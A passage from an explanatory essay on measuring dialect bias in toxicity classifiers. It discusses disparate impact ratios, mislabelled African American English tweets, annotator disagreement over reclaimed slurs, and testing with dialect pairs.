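| Posts the classifier flags | 280 | 100 |
| FPR and FNR according to the labels | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| True FPR | 20% | 0% |

Almost two-thirds of the classifier's flags in group A are wrong, even though all its decisions match the labels. It flags 28% of group A and 10% of group B, so the unfavourable ratio is 0.28/0.10 = 2.8, far outside the acceptance band. The favourable ratio is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths threshold.

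The favourable ratio is 0.8 because annotators mislabelled 20% of the harmless posts. Let b be the true base rate in both groups, and let e be the share of group A's harmless posts that annotators wrongly mark as toxic. The classifier flags b of group B's posts and b + (1 − b)e of group A's, so

DI_fav = (1 − b)(1 − e) / (1 − b) = 1 − e

DI_unfav = 1 + e(1 − b) / b

Under these assumptions, the favourable ratio measures the mislabelling directly, whatever the base rate. This makes the 0.8 threshold lenient, because annotators could mislabel a fifth of a group's harmless posts as toxic without the classifier failing the test. The unfavourable ratio depends heavily on the base rate. With the same 20% mislabelling, it is 10.8 if 2% of posts are toxic and 1.2 if half are.

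The second and third steps of the argument are sound. The 2019 experiment gives the first step some support, since annotators who thought about dialect or race marked fewer African American English tweets as toxic. But the evidence is mixed on how large the bias is and whose labels to trust. The fourth step is true only in a limited sense, because the ratio shows that a disparity exists but not why.

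### Other causes of the same ratios

In the example, a classifier flags 28% of group A's posts and 10% of group B's. At least two other situations would give the same flag rates, ratios and perfect error rates.

In the first case, 280 of group A's posts and 100 of group B's really are toxic, so the labels are correct and the classifier makes no mistakes.

In the second case, the researchers collected the two groups' posts differently. Suppose that 10% of each group's ordinary posts are toxic, and that all of group B's posts come from a random sample. Group A's posts include 750 random posts, of which 75 are toxic, and 250 found by searching for slurs, of which 205 are toxic. In total, 280 of group A's 1,000 posts are toxic. The Toxic aggregate of Halevy and colleagues similarly mixes posts from keyword searches and random samples.

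The 2019 paper provides a partial test. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Davidson tweets, then ran it on 56 million general tweets. These were not selected by keyword, so keyword searches can't explain a difference between the tweets being scored. The classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English, a ratio of 2.1. The researchers also ran it on tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey. The averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. These ratios compare average probabilities, so the ratios of flag rates could be somewhat different.

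This test doesn't rule out a real difference in how often the groups write offensive tweets. Sap and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profanity. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept their numbers and still deny that the classifier is biased.

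Their annotation experiment gives a very rough idea of how much of the disparity biased labels might explain. Annotators with no information about a tweet's author said "yes, could offend someone" 1.4 times as often as those who considered the author's race (42.5% against 30.1%). If the informed labels were correct and the classifier's rate of flagging AAE tweets fell by the same proportion, the ratio of 2.1 would drop to about 1.5. The remaining disparity could come from bias in the informed labels, from the classifier exaggerating patterns in its training data, or from real differences between the tweets.

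Ghimire describes the higher average toxicity scores of AAE tweets as a "clear systematic bias", but an unbiased model would also produce them if the AAE sample contained more insults.

The ratio's formula doesn't use labels, but the classifier learns from them. Suppose 10% of each group's posts are toxic, and annotators correctly label those but also mark 20% of the harmless posts as toxic. A classifier that copies them flags 28% of each group's posts, so both ratios are one even though both groups have bad labels. The ratios are also one if annotators' mistakes cancel out within a group, such as when they mark 45 of group A's harmless posts as toxic and miss 45 of its toxic ones.

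### Who benefits from a flag

In hiring, the favourable outcome is usually obvious because applicants want the job. A flag burdens a post's author but may protect someone else. Reporting both ratios, as Halevy and colleagues did, doesn't settle who benefits, because both describe what happens to authors.

Missed abuse can also harm members of the group whose ratio looks good. If AAE speakers mostly talk to one another, many targets of abusive AAE tweets will be AAE speakers too. Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) found in *Centering the Margins* that classifiers made larger errors on comments that mention unusual groups or combinations of groups. On one measure, the mean squared error was up to 70% higher for these comments than for others.

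A low unfavourable ratio can therefore mean very different things. Suppose 5% of posts in each dialect are toxic, and a classifier misses 20% of toxic SAE posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It then flags 8.75% of SAE posts. The table shows two ways it could treat AAE posts that would give a ratio near 0.5.

| | FNR for AAE | FPR for AAE | AAE flag rate | DI_unfav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
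| Fewer harmless posts flagged | 20% | 0.4% | 4.4% | 0.50 |
| All abuse missed | 100% | 5% | 4.75% | 0.54 |

In the first row, AAE authors of harmless posts are much better off, and the people whom AAE posts attack are as well protected as anyone else. In the second row, those authors gain nothing compared with SAE authors. Only people who post abuse benefit, and their victims have no protection.

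The ensemble wrongly flagged 0.8% of non-hateful AAE tweets, compared with 2.1% of non-hateful SAE tweets, and missed 80% of hateful AAE tweets, compared with 55% of hateful SAE tweets. Both differences contributed to its unfavourable ratio of 0.445 on the Hate aggregate. From the point of view of a tweet's author, it is fair to call this bias in favour of AAE, but a Black user who received the missed tweets would probably disagree.

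A platform that wants to know whether a low ratio is good news should estimate how much abuse the classifier misses and find out who that abuse targets.

### Seventeen misclassified tweets

Halevy and colleagues looked for biased labels by reading all 17 AAE tweets that their ensemble misclassified in one run. That count matches the ensemble's error rates on the Toxic aggregate.

| What they found | Tweets | Type of error |
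|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but annotators had labelled it toxic | 5 | False negative |
| Unclear whether it was toxic | 2 | False negative |
| Toxic, and wrongly treated as AAE | 3 | False negative |
| Toxic, but annotators had labelled it harmless | 1 | False positive |
| Used a slur or insult for a third party | 4 | False positive |
| Used a curse word or slur neutrally | 2 | False positive |

They judged that annotators had mislabelled six of the 17 tweets, or 35.3%. Annotators had wrongly labelled five as toxic, including one about growing up poor and eating cottage cheese three times a day. The sixth insulted someone over a mental illness, but annotators had labelled it harmless.

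The 35.3% covers only the 17 AAE tweets on which the ensemble and the annotators disagreed, so it doesn't estimate how many AAE tweets have wrong labels overall. Tweets with such disagreements are the most likely to be mislabeled. Halevy and colleagues didn't read the roughly 600 other AAE tweets, where the ensemble may have copied the annotators' mistakes. With only 17 tweets, the 95% interval is also wide, from about 17% to 59%. The researchers had built the model, and they knew each tweet's label and prediction when they judged it. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite an earlier study that questioned 10% to 15% of the labels in two widely used datasets, one of them the Davidson collection.

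The analysis still shows what kinds of mistakes occur. The ensemble wrongly flagged tweets that used "ass" or a reclaimed slur in ways AAE speakers consider ordinary, so even a classifier trained on the dialect hadn't learned these uses.

The ensemble was designed to protect AAE authors, but it let through racist tweets that resembled AAE. Of the three toxic tweets wrongly treated as AAE, Halevy and colleagues describe two as toxic to Black people, and one of these appears to mock the dialect. BERT flagged both, but the dialect model classified them as AAE and the second classifier removed the flags.

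### Reading a higher false negative rate as progress

Halevy and colleagues treat a higher false negative rate for tweets in African American English (AAE) as an improvement. They reason that annotators wrongly labelled many AAE tweets as toxic, so a model that has unlearned this bias will flag fewer of them and have more "false negatives" according to the labels.

In the earlier example, annotators labelled 280 of group A's posts as toxic, although only 100 were. A classifier that flagged only those 100 would be perfect, yet its false negative rate measured against the labels would be 64%, because the other 180 posts would count as false negatives. A classifier that flagged 100 of the 280 posts at random would have the same rate.

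| Classifier | Flag rate, group A | DI_unfav | FNR according to the labels | True FNR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the 100 toxic posts | 10% | 1.0 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags 100 of the 280 at random | 10% | 1.0 | 64% | 64% | 7% |

Neither the ratio nor the FNR distinguishes the perfect classifier from the one that flags at random. A classifier that never flags anything has the highest possible FNR, so a higher FNR is not always better.

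On the Toxic aggregate, the TF-IDF classifier missed 7.7% of toxic AAE tweets, compared with 0.8% for BERT. This higher FNR almost certainly isn't progress, because TF-IDF was a worse classifier. It also wrongly flagged 47% of harmless AAE tweets, compared with 30% for BERT.

The ensemble can only remove flags, so its FPR can't rise and its FNR can't fall, whichever flags it removes. Its apparent improvement is a slight drop in FPR for AAE (from 30.0% to 27.7%), while its FNR rose (from 0.8% to 1.6%). The change amounts to about five tweets per run. In the run that Halevy and colleagues examined, at least two of the flags that the second classifier removed were on tweets they agreed were toxic.

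They argue that many of the false negatives were mislabelled, so the ensemble improved more than they reported. Five of the ten false negatives support this argument, three count against it, and two are unclear. This is suggestive, but not enough to show that the ensemble unlearned the bias.

Researchers could confirm it by relabelling tweets in the following way:

- **Use more tweets.** They would run BERT and the ensemble on a large new collection of AAE tweets, to find several hundred flags that the ensemble removed.
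- **Include the flags that the ensemble kept.** They would draw one random sample from the removed flags and another from the kept ones, and mix in SAE tweets for comparison.
- **Hide the answers.** The new annotators, including AAE speakers, would not see the old labels or the classifiers' predictions.

If the ensemble had unlearned the bias, the new annotators would find a much larger share of harmless tweets among those it no longer flagged than among those it still flagged, for example 60% against 20%. If the shares were similar, the ensemble would just be flagging less. The original error analysis did not allow this comparison because it included no tweets that the ensemble had correctly flagged according to the labels.

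### Asking members of the group

Halevy and colleagues call for a new dataset in which members of the group label AAE tweets. Suvarna and colleagues tested a similar idea on texts about eight groups. They trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and measured how often it agreed with group members on 669 test texts. Before training, it agreed on 64.3% of them. Training on outsiders' labels raised agreement to 72.3%, on everyone's labels to 74.9%, and on members' labels to 75.2%.

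Members' labels did better than outsiders' labels by about 19 texts but better than the combined labels by only two. The comparison also favours members' labels because the researchers scored the test against them. The results support including members among the annotators but give little reason to exclude everyone else. Existing tools agreed with group members less often, at 63.6% for OpenAI's moderation endpoint and 58.6% for Perspective.

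Members of a group also disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of Black, LGBTQ and women's communities about slurs that some members of these communities have reclaimed. For each slur, annotators read 100 texts and decided whether they would report each as hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

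The annotators mostly came from professional networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that they do. But people with such similar careers might agree more than a random sample would. If they can't agree, a majority vote of three Black annotators is not a reliable "correct" label for a tweet with a reclaimed slur. Chance and colleagues also asked annotators to imagine that the tweet's author did or didn't belong to the group the slur targets. For the n-word and the f-word, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators' answers for an author outside the group.

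### Predicting each group's answers

Developers can also train a model to predict how different people would label a text, instead of one merged label. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, built a model that first predicts which group a text targets and then predicts how members of that group would rate it. It was 22% better than their baseline at predicting individual annotators' ratings and 33% better at predicting how much annotators would disagree. Asking annotators about their experiences online could replace collecting much of their demographic information, which would make the method less intrusive.

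A developer could use a model that predicts what different groups of people would flag to compute several ratios, such as one based on AAE speakers' judgments and another based on everyone else's. If the unfavourable ratio were 1.1 using AAE speakers' judgments and 2.5 using everyone else's, the choice of annotators would account for most of the disparity.

Predicting each annotator's labels separately doesn't always work. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset whose annotators labeled each post as hateful, offensive or neither. A standard model was right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. A model with separate predictions for each annotator had a larger gap, of 28 points. But it was less confident in its mistakes on disputed posts, with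 an average confidence of 0.50, compared with 0.71 for the standard model.

They also found that 42.6% of the disagreement was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. That part of the disagreement doesn't affect a ratio if the classifier flags both kinds of post, but it matters a great deal if it flags only hate speech.

Most datasets probably have too few annotators for reliable predictions about groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that researchers need up to 20 annotators per comment to attribute split opinions to particular groups, while many datasets have three to five. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, report nothing about who the annotators were.

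### Reporting ratios under several sets of labels

Replacing the test labels does not change a trained classifier's disparate impact ratios. It does change the error rates and the ratio in the labels themselves, which is the share of AAE texts that annotators marked as toxic divided by the share of SAE texts they marked as toxic. Researchers can report that ratio for each set of labels, and can also retrain the classifier on each set and compare the results.

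The 2019 experiment shows how much this could matter. Suppose annotators mark 30% of SAE tweets as offensive to someone, whatever they know about the author. The 30% figure is invented, but the AAE figures are real.

| Information given to annotators | AAE tweets marked offensive | Ratio to SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 1.42 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 1.10 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 1.00 |

With an upper limit of 1.2, a classifier that copied the first set of labels would fail, and one that copied either of the other sets would pass. A developer who published only one of these ratios would be taking a side in the dispute over how to label AAE without telling the reader.

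Goyal and colleagues published all 382,500 individual annotations from their three pools, so anyone can train a classifier on each pool's labels and compare the resulting ratios. Language models can supply extra labels cheaply, but they are a poor substitute for people here. Most of the 19 models in Törnberg's study rated AAE messages as more toxic and AAE speakers as less intelligent and less self-disciplined.

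### Texts that differ only in dialect

Testing a classifier on pairs of texts that have the same meaning and differ only in dialect avoids much of the dispute over labels. If the classifier flags only the African American English version, it is treating the dialect itself as toxic, whatever anyone thinks of the content. Neither keyword searches nor real differences in base rates can explain the gap, because both groups contain the same content.

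In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95%. Kim and colleagues used the same approach for their image-generator prompts.

Pairs also make it easier to rule out chance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, a classifier flags both versions in 40, only the AAE version in 60, and only the SAE version in 10. The flag rates are 10% for AAE and 5% for SAE, so the unfavourable ratio is 2.0. Without a dialect effect, the 70 pairs with different results should split about evenly, and a split of 60 to 10 would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

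The main difficulty is the quality of the pairs, because a language model that turns SAE into AAE, as in Kim and colleagues' study, may exaggerate the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) instead starts with real tweets that a dialect model identified as AAE, so a person wrote the AAE text. A language model then translates the tweets into SAE, and three native AAE speakers check the results. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used both machine-translated and human-written AAE to test reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on AAE texts than on the mainstream English versions. None of this work tested toxicity classifiers, but the same pairs would work for testing them.

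Some AAE sentences have no neutral translation. Perspective scored a greeting with a reclaimed slur at 90% and "What's up, bro!" at 7%. Sap and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, citing research on how AAE speakers understand the greeting. But Chance and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about texts with the same slur, and some might not accept that the two greetings are equally harmless. Researchers could report the ratio separately for pairs with and without reclaimed slurs, because a high ratio on the pairs without them would be hard to explain by anything except dialect.
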